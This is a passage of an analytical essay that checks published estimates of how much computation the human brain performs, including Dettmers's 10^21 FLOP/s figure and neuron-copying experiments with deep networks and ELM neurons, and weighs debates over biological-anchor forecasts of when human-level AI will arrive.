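Strangely, the formula implies that at every time step a computer would have to pair each of a neuron's 10,000 synapses with each of its 250 dendritic branches. For each pair, it would combine each of the synapse's last five states with each of the branch's last five states. This comes to 10,000 × 250 × 25, or 62.5 million, operations per neuron at each time step, with 200 time steps a second.

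Byrnes first objects to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. Each synapse sits on one branch, and in most of the pairs the synapse and the branch aren't on the same dendrite. If activity in one dendrite affects another, calculating the effect requires only a summary of that activity, such as whether the first dendrite has just produced a spike. A computer can therefore process each synapse once, add up the effects on each branch and then process each branch once. This takes 10,000 plus 250 steps, not 10,000 times 250.

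He also sees no need to go back over the last five time steps. Charge does linger in a dendrite, but a program can keep track of it with a running value:

new charge = (fraction that remains) × (old charge) + new input

The old charge already includes the fading effects of earlier inputs, so the program can discard those inputs, which removes both factors of five.

Finally, in a typical time step, most synapses haven't received a spike for hundreds of milliseconds, so a program that skips these inactive synapses cuts the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

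| Change, each added to the ones above | Operations per neuron per time step |
|---|---|
| Dettmers's formula | 62,500,000 |
| Add synapses and branches | about 256,000 |
| Keep a running value | about 10,000 |
| Skip silent synapses | about 1,000 |

The reduction is about 60,000-fold, though Byrnes puts it at roughly 50,000. Dividing Dettmers's total by 50,000 gives about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. Byrnes asks readers not to call this his estimate. He is only pointing out an error in Dettmers's calculation, and says he has no figure of his own and defers to Carlsmith's report.

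In December 2025 he added a note to the post saying that he no longer endorsed many details in its opening part, which covers how much compute brain-like algorithms need. He also said he was more confident than ever in his argument against the 10^21 figure.

### Which parts of the estimate survive

Byrnes's objection to the multiplication seems decisive, and Dettmers had already conceded much of it. In 2015 a reader named Herbert asked why he multiplied the two numbers. Dettmers replied with the standard formula for the amount of computation in a convolution, which multiplies the size of the input by the size of the filter. That formula is correct for an image, because the network applies the same filter at every position. Herbert answered that a synapse stays in one place and directly affects only the voltage there. Dettmers agreed that this was "problematic in my model", but saw no better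 way to compare neurons with digital computers. He later accepted another reader's point that a neuron is more like one filter at one position than a whole layer of them, and said this would change his estimate too.

The multiplication matters most for Purkinje cells, which are very large neurons in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Dettmers gives each of them about 100,000 synapses and a dendritic filter with 10 × 1,000 × 5 entries. By his method, the brain's 100 million Purkinje cells would perform 5 × 10^20 operations per second, about half his total, although they make up about one in every 860 neurons. Adding the synapses and filter entries instead of multiplying them lowers the figure to about 10^16.

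Granule cells, tiny neurons in the same region, have the opposite problem. They make up 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and Dettmers himself says each has about 15 inputs, yet he uses 10,000 for every neuron. Correcting the figures for both kinds of cell hardly changes the result, though. His method then gives about 5 × 10^16 for the granule cells, 5 × 10^20 for the Purkinje cells and 4.5 × 10^20 for all the others, a total of about 9.5 × 10^20. The total therefore depends much more on the multiplication than on treating all neurons alike.

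The factor of 200 is reasonable if it means how many times a second a program updates each neuron, as Byrnes reads it. As an average firing rate, it would be hundreds of times too high. Even as an update rate, it doesn't fit with the five time steps, because five steps at 200 updates a second cover only 25 milliseconds, far less than the time people need to recognise an object. If each step lasts as long as a video frame, the program needs only 30 updates a second, and the total falls to 1.6 × 10^20 before any other correction.

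Byrnes's estimate may be too low, because it allows only about one operation per branch at each step, and a realistic model of a branch could need many more. For example, each of the 250 branches could get its own set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the detailed model of ion channels that Carlsmith treats as a high estimate for a whole neuron. At 120 FLOP per branch every tenth of a millisecond, 86 billion neurons would take about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This is far above Carlsmith's range but about 40 times less than Dettmers's figure. So simulating the brain could take much more computation than a synapse count suggests because of its dendrites, although Dettmers's formula doesn't show this. How much more depends on how closely a model has to follow the dendrites, which experiments on real and simulated neurons would have to settle.

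Simpler models can need much less computation. Another reader of the essay pointed to a Japanese project that had simulated a cat's cerebellum, with a billion neurons, in real time on a 2-petaflops computer. That is 2 million FLOP/s per neuron, about 6,000 times less than Dettmers estimates. Dettmers answered that such models are too simple to tell us much about what the brain does. In the essay he similarly objects that brain simulations can reproduce realistic activity without recognising an object or storing a memory. The cat simulation is therefore weak evidence that a useful model would also need little computation.

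Carlsmith's energy figures also make it doubtful that the brain performs 10^21 operations per second, since each molecule of ATP would have to power at least five of them. A computer may need 10^21 FLOP/s to run Dettmers's model, but that doesn't show that the brain performs that many operations.

These corrections reduce the target 50,000-fold, which removes more than 15 of the 21 doublings. A supercomputer would then reach the target around 2031 instead of 2078 with a doubling every three years, and would have reached it in about 2024 with one every 1.8 years.

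### Whether a simulation can set a minimum

Even if the 10^21 figure were correct, the biology that Dettmers leaves out would make it a lower bound only on the computation needed to simulate the brain in detail. As with Carlsmith's bridge, a working model would show only that its own amount of computation was enough, not that human-level AI required that much.

Several readers made this point by applying the same reasoning to computer chips, where the amount of computation needed to simulate every transistor is unrelated to how much arithmetic the chip can do. When a reader called Anton raised this objection, Dettmers said he thought it was "quite right".

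The resources one system needs to imitate another also depend on how badly the two are matched. In one experiment, an artificial network needed about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated cortical neuron. A commenter on *It Takes 5 Layers and 1000 Artificial Neurons*, an online post about the result, suggested trying the reverse, since it might also take many biological neurons to imitate an artificial one. If so, the two numbers couldn't both measure how much more powerful one kind of neuron is than the other.

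Programmers can also get the same result with less work. Even if the brain performs convolutions one multiplication at a time, a computer can use the fast Fourier transform, a shortcut that needs far fewer operations for large filters. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives this example and suggests that a true minimum for the brain's computation would have to come from having a person simulate a computer. Someone working through a program with pencil and paper does everything the computer does, only very slowly, so human intelligence must be equivalent to at least that much computation. The commenter admits that this minimum is too low to be useful for forecasting.

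The argument would be stronger if human-level AI required whole brain emulation, meaning a working copy of a particular brain in software. Another commenter says that Dettmers's analysis becomes much more reasonable if it is read as being about emulation. The chemistry he leaves out might then matter a lot, since a copy has to preserve whatever makes the original behave as it does. But Dettmers says that AI won't have to replicate everything.

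A 10^21 requirement can't be ruled out either. One of the same commenters quotes forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of the computing speed that human-level AI would need. The median was 6.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the requirement would be above 4.1 × 10^20. The commenter concludes that Dettmers was overconfident in one model, not that his number must be wrong.

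Dettmers offered one defence after he accepted the transistor objection. Engineers can often remove 90% of a trained network's parameters without making it worse, but they usually have to train the larger network first. Perhaps a brain also needs a lot of apparently useless activity to find the useful part. If so, a learning system may need much more computation than one that has finished learning. But the 10^21 figure doesn't show how much more, because his model leaves out learning.

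## The case that brain comparisons cannot date human-level AI

The dispute over Dettmers's figure matters for forecasting only if we can use the brain's computation to help estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, thinks it is almost useless for this. He argued this in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as imaginary arguments with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

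### Why equal computation might predict nothing

In Yudkowsky's account, the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need, given what they know. In symbols, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

The computing power needed for human-level AI depends on how much we know about building it. Forecasters can plot the available computing power on a graph, but nobody knows how to measure that knowledge, and we know almost nothing about how much computing power a given level of knowledge would require. We can learn from the brain only how much computation evolution's design uses, and engineers will work very differently.

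Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will reach human level once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this would be silly. In his view, comparing their computation seems more sensible only because we don't know the details of how they use it.

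Computation is a better guide than energy, though. Kaplan and colleagues found that language models improve steadily with more computation, while energy helps only by powering that computation. We can use this trend to compare a large model with a smaller one, but not to work out how large a model has to be to match a person, which is what forecasters hope to learn from the brain.

Yudkowsky is confident that a well-designed machine could match a person with less computation than the brain uses. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones running side by side, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps depend on the result of the previous one. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a quick act of perception can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain may make up for this by performing a huge number of operations at once.

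He also says that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires. This is weaker evidence, because published estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to 100 million-fold, and a brain could waste energy without wasting operations. In any case, these arguments concern what somebody could build with enough knowledge, and they don't show when anyone will have it.

### Whether knowledge improves at a steady rate

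Cotra allows for growing knowledge in her model by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky objects that new knowledge leads people to build different kinds of AI, as well as reducing the computation that the existing kind needs.

He tests the assumption by applying it to the past. The assumption implies that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and larger networks didn't help much. The winning entry in 2007 in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings combined 107 models, because there was no standard way to get better results by putting more computation into one.

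Epoch AI has since measured algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. At that rate, 15 years of progress would be equivalent to 14 million times as much computation. That makes the implication less absurd, although no amount of extra computation helps a method that has stopped improving.

For people who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests a range of computing requirements. Someone with no idea how to design a mind might have to repeat evolution, which one estimate puts at 10^43 operations, while someone who knew exactly how might need only as much computation as a single brain. He credits gradient descent with lowering the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. At its recent growth rate of about 3.6-fold a year, physical computing power would take 18 years to increase by the same factor.

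Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late, which doesn't fit well with calling her estimate uninformative. His imaginary opponents raise this objection, and he concedes that it is partly fair. He replies that her calculation provides very little evidence about the date, and that he has other reasons to expect AI sooner.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Yudkowsky's essay presents Cotra's report as the latest in a long line of failed forecasts. An early one came from the mathematician I. J. Good in 1970. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, Good started from an estimate that the brain has 10^12 neurons, assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking, and expected an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years. The forecasts by Good, Moravec and Kurzweil look quite different once their predictions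 about hardware are separated from those about intelligence:

| Forecast | Hardware | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | Components keep shrinking: correct | Intelligent machine between 1983 and 2003: wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010: correct, and early | Human-level AI around 2010: wrong |
| Moravec, 1998 | Affordable machines match the brain (10^14) in the 2020s: about right | None tied to that date |
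| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023: wrong | None tied to that date |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines reach 10^16 by 2020: correct for supercomputers | Human-level AI around 2029: not yet due |

Kurzweil's forecast was furthest off on price. Nvidia's GH200 costs far more than $1,000, and its nominal peak of 10^15 FLOP/s is only a twentieth of what he expected $1,000 to buy. Using the lower brain estimate from his 2024 book, 10^14, would make the forecast much more accurate.

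His 2005 forecast also had a higher hardware target of 10^19 calculations per second, which he thought it would take to emulate all the brain's parts (*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2022). By 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku was about 40 times faster than 10^16 calculations per second, but it would have needed to be about 25 times faster still to reach the higher target.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the 2029 date for human-level AI and describes it as an extrapolation of technology trends to the point where machines can emulate a brain. Kurzweil has also bet that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which three judges question an AI and three people and try to identify the AI.

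This record is evidence against inferring intelligence from hardware. By 2020 Fugaku was 40,000 times faster than Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain, and human-level AI still hadn't arrived. If it arrives in the 2030s, Moravec will have been wrong by 20 to 30 years, about as long as the 22 years he was forecasting. That would be a poor result for anyone who needed a date, although his forecast would still be closer than the common assumption that human-level AI was too remote to think about.

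Cotra's defenders can point out that these forecasts left out training, which her model includes. Yudkowsky replies that this omission is obvious only in hindsight. In 1988 a programmer could write a chess program and run it without first using large amounts of computation to train it. Moravec had no way to know that a different kind of AI would become dominant 20 years later, and Cotra may be missing something equally important. This is a good reason to expect large errors, but it applies to any long-range forecast of AI, including those that don't use brain comparisons.

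Yudkowsky also suspects that forecasters settle on dates that sound reasonable. He cites a rule from the writer Charles Platt that people always predict human-level AI in 30 years. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fits the rule exactly, but other brain-based forecasts fit less well. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil predicted it 22 to 24 years ahead, and by 2022 Cotra's median was 18 years away.

### A complicated model with a few weak inputs

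The blogger Nostalgebraist argued more narrowly that Cotra's model looks sophisticated but its answer depends on one or two inputs that are little more than guesses. According to Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist saw the model as a wrapper around Moore's law. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, people will eventually be able to afford almost any computation, even a simulation of all of evolution.

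Nostalgebraist found that if computers never got any cheaper than they were in 2020, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from 78% to 34%. That is a big drop, but the assumption is extreme and 34% is still substantial, so the forecast does not depend entirely on Moore's law. Alexander adds that every forecast has background assumptions, and that someone who accepts this one still has to work out when there will be enough computation.

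Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers. That forecast turned out to cause most of her error, so the general criticism was right even though its main example was not. This criticism also leaves more room for improving the model than Yudkowsky's does, since people can measure algorithmic progress and correct the model, while he thinks no correction can fix it.

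### Limits instead of a date

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agrees in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* with most of the criticisms he has heard, but still finds the method useful. He thinks AI almost certainly won't develop as modeled, through one enormous training run on very long tasks. He expects narrow systems to become profitable, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work until some combination of them can automate much of science.

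He also admits that the model treats computation as the only major obstacle, when it may be harder to set up training in which an AI can practise the most important tasks. Climate models try to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so he doesn't read its median as the most likely year. He uses it to judge which probabilities are reasonable:

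| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The limits for 2060 and 2100 are based on how much computation Cotra expects people will be able to afford. By 2060 they could train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that need huge amounts of computation for a single attempt, and they would have had about 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could perform as many computations as all the animals in history. Cotra's report similarly argues that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody has plausibly taken it or found a cheaper one.

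Yudkowsky answers that a route that takes enormous computation sets a limit only if it works. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected from GPT-4. Language models have since far surpassed GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky. But their progress tests Yudkowsky's guess only imperfectly, because developers also changed how they train and use the models.

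Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 above 50%, a limit that now looks too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds that prediction markets and forecasts based on computation now centre on the 2030s. Knowing when an expensive method will become affordable gives a reason to expect human-level AI by then, but much less reason to think it won't come earlier, since somebody may find a cheaper method or computing power may grow faster than expected.

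### Whether a new approach overtook the forecast

Yudkowsky expected some new approach to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. In 2026 Alexander judged that none had. The scaling laws had mostly held, and he saw only one notable break since her forecast, which came around 2024. Developers began to let models do much more computation while working on an answer, and the length of the tasks models could complete started to grow faster. He doesn't think this change was big enough to count as a new paradigm.

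On this view, Cotra's method held up even though her predicted date was about twenty years too late. Alexander also gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI before 2050. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better in the meantime, and deep learning has succeeded quickly.

The claim that no new approach arrived is open to dispute. Yudkowsky wrote that even a fairly small change within deep learning would invalidate Cotra's numbers if it cut the compute required by more than half in two years. At the measured rate of threefold a year, better algorithms cut it ninefold in two years. By Yudkowsky's standard, this progress invalidated Cotra's calculation, but Alexander treats it as a correction to one of the inputs.

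Yudkowsky's example of such a change was mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some parts of a network for each input. He didn't expect it to lead anywhere, but many large models now use it. The extra computation that models do while answering is also harder to fit into Cotra's framework than Alexander suggests. Cotra assumed a model would do a roughly fixed amount of computation for each second of human thought. Today a model can use far more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one, so there may be no single rate to compare with the brain's.

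A second doubt is whether Cotra's date was twenty years late, since human-level AI hasn't arrived. Alexander compares her date with current forecasts and says a recalculated date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". But many current forecasts use the same data on computing power, so their agreement with the recalculation isn't independent evidence. The recalculation also depends partly on a guess about what today's AI can do.

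Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, close to Cotra's. That survey is old by the standards of AI, and its median was 13 years earlier than that of a survey conducted the year before.

Yudkowsky's own predictions are also difficult to score. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, mentions that Yudkowsky had accepted even odds on AI destroying humanity by 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy of letting badly reasoned forecasts guide its funding. A commenter replied that Cotra's dates hadn't clearly aged worse than Yudkowsky's. In December 2022 Yudkowsky had written that children conceived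 then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which the commenter took to imply a median of about 2028 for human extinction.

Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to give a bad estimate. That is reasonable advice for someone asked to name a year, but a funder deciding how much to spend on AI safety still has to judge whether AI is more likely in ten years or fifty. Karnofsky's limits are meant to help with that decision.

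### Where the three views part

Yudkowsky makes a strong case against reading a year off an estimate of the brain's computation. Whether such an estimate can at least narrow the range depends on four questions:

- **How much of a neuron's detail matters?** Carlsmith and Dettmers disagree about this, but for Yudkowsky the answer hardly affects the date, because engineers won't be copying neurons.
- **How efficiently can machines learn?** A method that learned from as little experience as a person needs could remove most of the training computation in Cotra's forecast.
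- **Will computing power keep growing?** Cotra's forecast needs growth to continue for decades. Dettmers thinks chips are already close to their physical limits, which would leave the more demanding anchors out of reach.
- **What do existing AI systems show?** If they already do much of people's cognitive work with less computation than the brain seems to use, it becomes harder to believe that human-level AI needs 10^21 FLOP/s. If they use more and still fail at things people find easy, then matching the brain's computation isn't enough with current methods.

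## How much of a neuron's detail does its computation need?

Estimates of the brain's computation differ so much mainly because nobody knows how closely a machine has to reproduce what happens inside a neuron. In a 2008 study of whole brain emulation for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation a working software copy of a human brain would take at each level of biological detail, and in which year $1 million would first buy that much. They gave two dates for each level because the price of computation was falling faster for supercomputers than for ordinary computers.

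| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
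| Single molecules, with their random motion | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

Simulating the electrical activity inside each cell, rather than groups of neurons, raises the computing requirement 10 million-fold and delays the date by 25 to 45 years. Experts at the workshop behind the study leaned towards the electrical level, though this was their judgement rather than a finding. The Future of Humanity Institute used their view as the starting point for its 2014 model of emulation timing. In MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene, who works on brain emulation, objects that the study never addressed how to work out what an unknown system is doing, and that the right level of detail depends on this.

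The figure of 10^22 FLOP/s for electrical activity also seems to be ten times too high. It is based on about 1,000 FLOP per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments (short stretches of dendrite), which comes to 10^21 FLOP/s. The table gets 10^22 because it multiplies by 10,000 time steps a second instead of 1,000 milliseconds. An appendix gets about 10^18 for the same equations because it leaves out the conversion to seconds.

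### What one neuron can compute

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, the most common kind of excitatory cell in the cortex, to test the assumption that dendrites are passive cables. They stimulated many combinations of the model's synapses and tried to predict how strongly it would respond. An artificial network with one layer explained 82% of the variation, and one with two layers explained 94%, according to a table in Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving. In the two-layer network, the hidden units represent the dendrites and the output unit represents the cell body, as the review *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains.

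The second layer adds little computation. A program still adds each input once, to the total for its branch. It then applies a non-linear function to each branch's total as well as to the total for the whole cell.

In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that in human neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, some dendritic spikes were largest when the input only just reached the threshold, and shrank as the input grew stronger. Normally, a stronger input to a dendrite produces a response at least as large as a weaker one does. A branch with such spikes can compute exclusive-or, which means it responds when either of two inputs is active but not when both are.

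A single standard artificial neuron can't compute exclusive-or (XOR), which requires it to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Suppose it fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, and each input is either 0 or 1. It has to stay silent when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It has to fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the neuron fires when both inputs are active, which XOR doesn't allow.

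For a computer, however, exclusive-or is very cheap. If f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, then

exclusive-or = f(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × f(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which takes about half a dozen operations. Gidon's result means that one dendrite can do a job that usually takes several artificial neurons, but it doesn't imply that the job takes much computation.

### Copying a neuron spike by spike

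Poirazi's network predicted average firing rates. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to predict individual spikes to the nearest millisecond. They used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in each stretch of dendrite. They fed it random spikes, at rates up to the equivalent of 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike a second each and 2,000 inhibitory synapses receiving four. The simulated cell fired about once a second.

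They then trained artificial networks to predict, for each millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded, explaining 94.6% of the variation in voltage. This kind of network slides its filters along a stretch of time, as an image network slides them across a picture. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed and that the network also worked well on inputs very different from its training data.

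Most of this depth came from NMDA receptors. Neurotransmitter released at an excitatory synapse can open two main kinds of channel in the receiving cell. AMPA receptors open whenever the neurotransmitter reaches them, and in the simulation their effect fades over about 3 milliseconds. NMDA receptors also need nearby activity to have raised the local voltage, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks their channel. Their effect lasts tens of milliseconds. A synapse with NMDA receptors therefore has more influence if its neighbours have recently been active, and a group of these synapses can together set off a dendritic spike.

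When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units copied the cell just as well. Four hidden units were enough to copy a single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses. The large network seems to be necessary only when many such branches interact.

The number of layers can be a misleading measure of how much computation a network performs, though, because a single wide layer can take nearly as much as a deep network. The simulated cell has 1,278 input channels, so a layer of 128 units that receives the past 40 milliseconds of every channel needs 1,278 × 128 × 40, or about 6.5 million, weights.

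### What it would cost to copy every neuron

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, put the size of the seven-layer network at about 10 million parameters. If a program stores the results from earlier moments, it uses each parameter about once per millisecond, at 2 FLOP a time. That comes to 2 × 10^7 FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For the whole brain,

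(2 × 10^10) × (8.6 × 10^10) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

This figure is close to the one Dettmers got by multiplying synapses by dendritic branches, but the match doesn't show that his estimate is right. A network's size measures how hard it is for that kind of network to imitate a neuron, which can be very different from how much the neuron computes.

A network that copies a neuron model can need far more computation than the model itself. Beniaguev and colleagues first copied an integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when it reaches a threshold. Their network did this almost perfectly with one hidden unit, which took a weighted sum of the last 80 milliseconds of activity at 100 synapses. That requires 8,000 weights, or 16,000 FLOP per millisecond. The integrate-and-fire model itself takes only about 5 FLOP per millisecond, according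 to Sandberg and Bostrom's study, plus an addition whenever a spike arrives. The copy therefore used about 3,000 times as much computation as the original.

The waste comes from the network's lack of memory, which forces it to reprocess the last 80 milliseconds of input at every step, while the neuron keeps a running total. Byrnes removed the same kind of waste from Dettmers's formula. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, since they tried only two types of network and training may have missed smaller solutions.

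Spieler and colleagues designed a better match, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron. The most economical version works as follows:

1. Each incoming spike leaves a trace at its synapse, which fades over about 5 milliseconds.
2. The model adds up the traces of neighbouring synapses to get one total for each of 45 branches.
3. A small network with one hidden layer combines these totals with the contents of the neuron's memory.
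4. The result updates about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own rate.
5. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the chance of a spike.

This version has 8,104 parameters and copies the simulated layer-5 cell at least as well as the network with 10 million. A smaller one with 5,329 parameters still meets the standard for a good fit. The estimates in the table use the same 2 FLOP per parameter per millisecond for each model, and assume every neuron in the brain needs its own copy of the model.

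| Model | Parameters | Good fit? | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | Yes | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | Yes | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron without branches | 53,000 | Yes | 9 × 10^18 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | Yes | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Smallest ELM neuron that fits | 5,329 | Yes | 9 × 10^17 |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | No | 2 × 10^17 |

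Choosing a more suitable kind of model reduces the estimate more than a thousandfold, although the cell being copied is exactly the same.

Even 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s is probably too high. About 4,500 of the 8,104 parameters are synaptic weights. Because all the synaptic traces fade at the same rate, a program can keep one running total for each branch and do work for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Counting only the other 3,600 parameters gives about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Also, 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells, which have only a few inputs each and should need far simpler models. Leaving them out reduces the total to about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

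That is still about three times the top of the range Carlsmith got by allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, but around 4,000 times lower than Dettmers's estimate. If a machine has to reproduce everything this simulated neuron does, brain estimates of 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s look more plausible than 10^15.

Human neurons may take more computation to copy than the simulated rat neuron. The unusual dendritic spikes that Gidon and colleagues reported were in human cells, and Beniaguev and colleagues suggest comparing species by the size of network needed to copy their neurons. Even if a human neuron took ten times as much computation as the rat's, the reduced estimate would rise only to 2.6 × 10^18, about 1/400 of 10^21.

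### How accurate a copy has to be

All these models had to reach a score of about 0.991. The score is the chance that a model predicts a higher probability of firing for a random millisecond with a spike than for a random millisecond without one. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The integrate-and-fire neuron scored 0.912.

A score of 0.991 still allows many false alarms relative to real spikes, because the simulated cell is silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. Beniaguev and colleagues set their network to raise a false alarm in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two a second for a cell that fires about once a second. Some of these are near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as a false alarm.

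Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, found that a model can get a high score of this kind despite an important error. They simulated a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with the inputs it might receive as an animal ran around a circular track. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in the cell's voltage, about as much as a deep network did. But it missed the small, brief bumps caused by sodium spikes in the dendrites, which strongly influenced when the cell fired. Predictions that took dendritic spikes into account got about the same score on the usual measure as predictions that didn't.

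To capture the bumps better, Kim and colleagues gave each unit in their model its own internal dynamics, so that it could respond briefly to a lasting input. The model then explained more than twice as much of the bumps' variation. Adding layers of ordinary units didn't have the same effect. A copy may therefore need the right kind of detail more than a larger network, and the extra accuracy may take little extra computation.

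Simple models can do well when an experiment bypasses the dendrites. Carlsmith lists studies in which researchers injected current straight into the cell bodies of real pyramidal neurons, and simple models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes. The integrate-and-fire neuron's low score on the layer-5 data suggests that such tests make neurons look too simple. But the layer-5 cell is itself a simulation, and nobody knows how closely it matches a real cell under normal conditions, because nobody can record every input to a living neuron's dendrites.

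No one knows how exact a copy of the brain needs to be to work. In one simulation that Carlsmith cites, adding a single spike completely changed the network's activity within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts the timing of spikes, so they can't depend on the exact timing of every spike. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain, though some senses do rely on very precise timing. He also warns that a model can predict a lot about the brain without reproducing what matters, just as someone could predict the volume of a conversation and who speaks next without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

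### Copying a neuron's output and using it

A perfect copy of a neuron might include behaviour that serves no purpose, just as a detailed simulation of a transistor includes far more than whether it is on or off. Much of the complexity in a neuron's response to random spikes could make no difference to what the brain can do.

The experiments can't rule this out, because they measure how complicated a neuron's response is, not whether other neurons use it. Spieler and colleagues point out that no real neuron performs the task of copying another neuron. Modeling a larger circuit might also take less computation per neuron. If the peculiarities of individual cells average out across thousands of cells, a program that models the whole group can omit those peculiarities.

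One plausible use for dendrites, recognising patterns of activity, needs little computation. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) showed that a neuron with several thousand synapses on active dendrites could recognise hundreds of separate patterns, even with a lot of noise. This can be as simple as counting how many synapses on a short stretch of dendrite are active at once and checking whether the count is high enough.

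Some evidence also suggests that more complicated units are useful. Spieler and colleagues tested their ELM neuron on adding two spoken digits, which it received one after the other as spikes. A single ELM neuron with 186,000 parameters did better than an LSTM with 956,000. Another ELM neuron received an image one pixel at a time and judged with 77% accuracy whether a path connected two dots. Several larger networks failed completely at this task. But the ELM neurons in these tests were much larger than the one that copied the layer-5 cell, and they were trained with a method that brains probably don't use. Spieler and colleagues therefore warn against drawing conclusions about what a single biological neuron can learn.

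A neuron's complexity may also matter more for running a brain than for training one. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that only the synapses learn, while the deeper layers of the equivalent network stay fixed because they represent the physics of the cell. A neuron with 10,000 synapses would then have about 10,000 adjustable weights rather than 10 million. Cotra's formula assumes that the number of parameters grows in proportion to running compute, so applying it to the compute needed to run the equivalent network would overstate how much the brain has to learn.

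### Molecules, genes and glia

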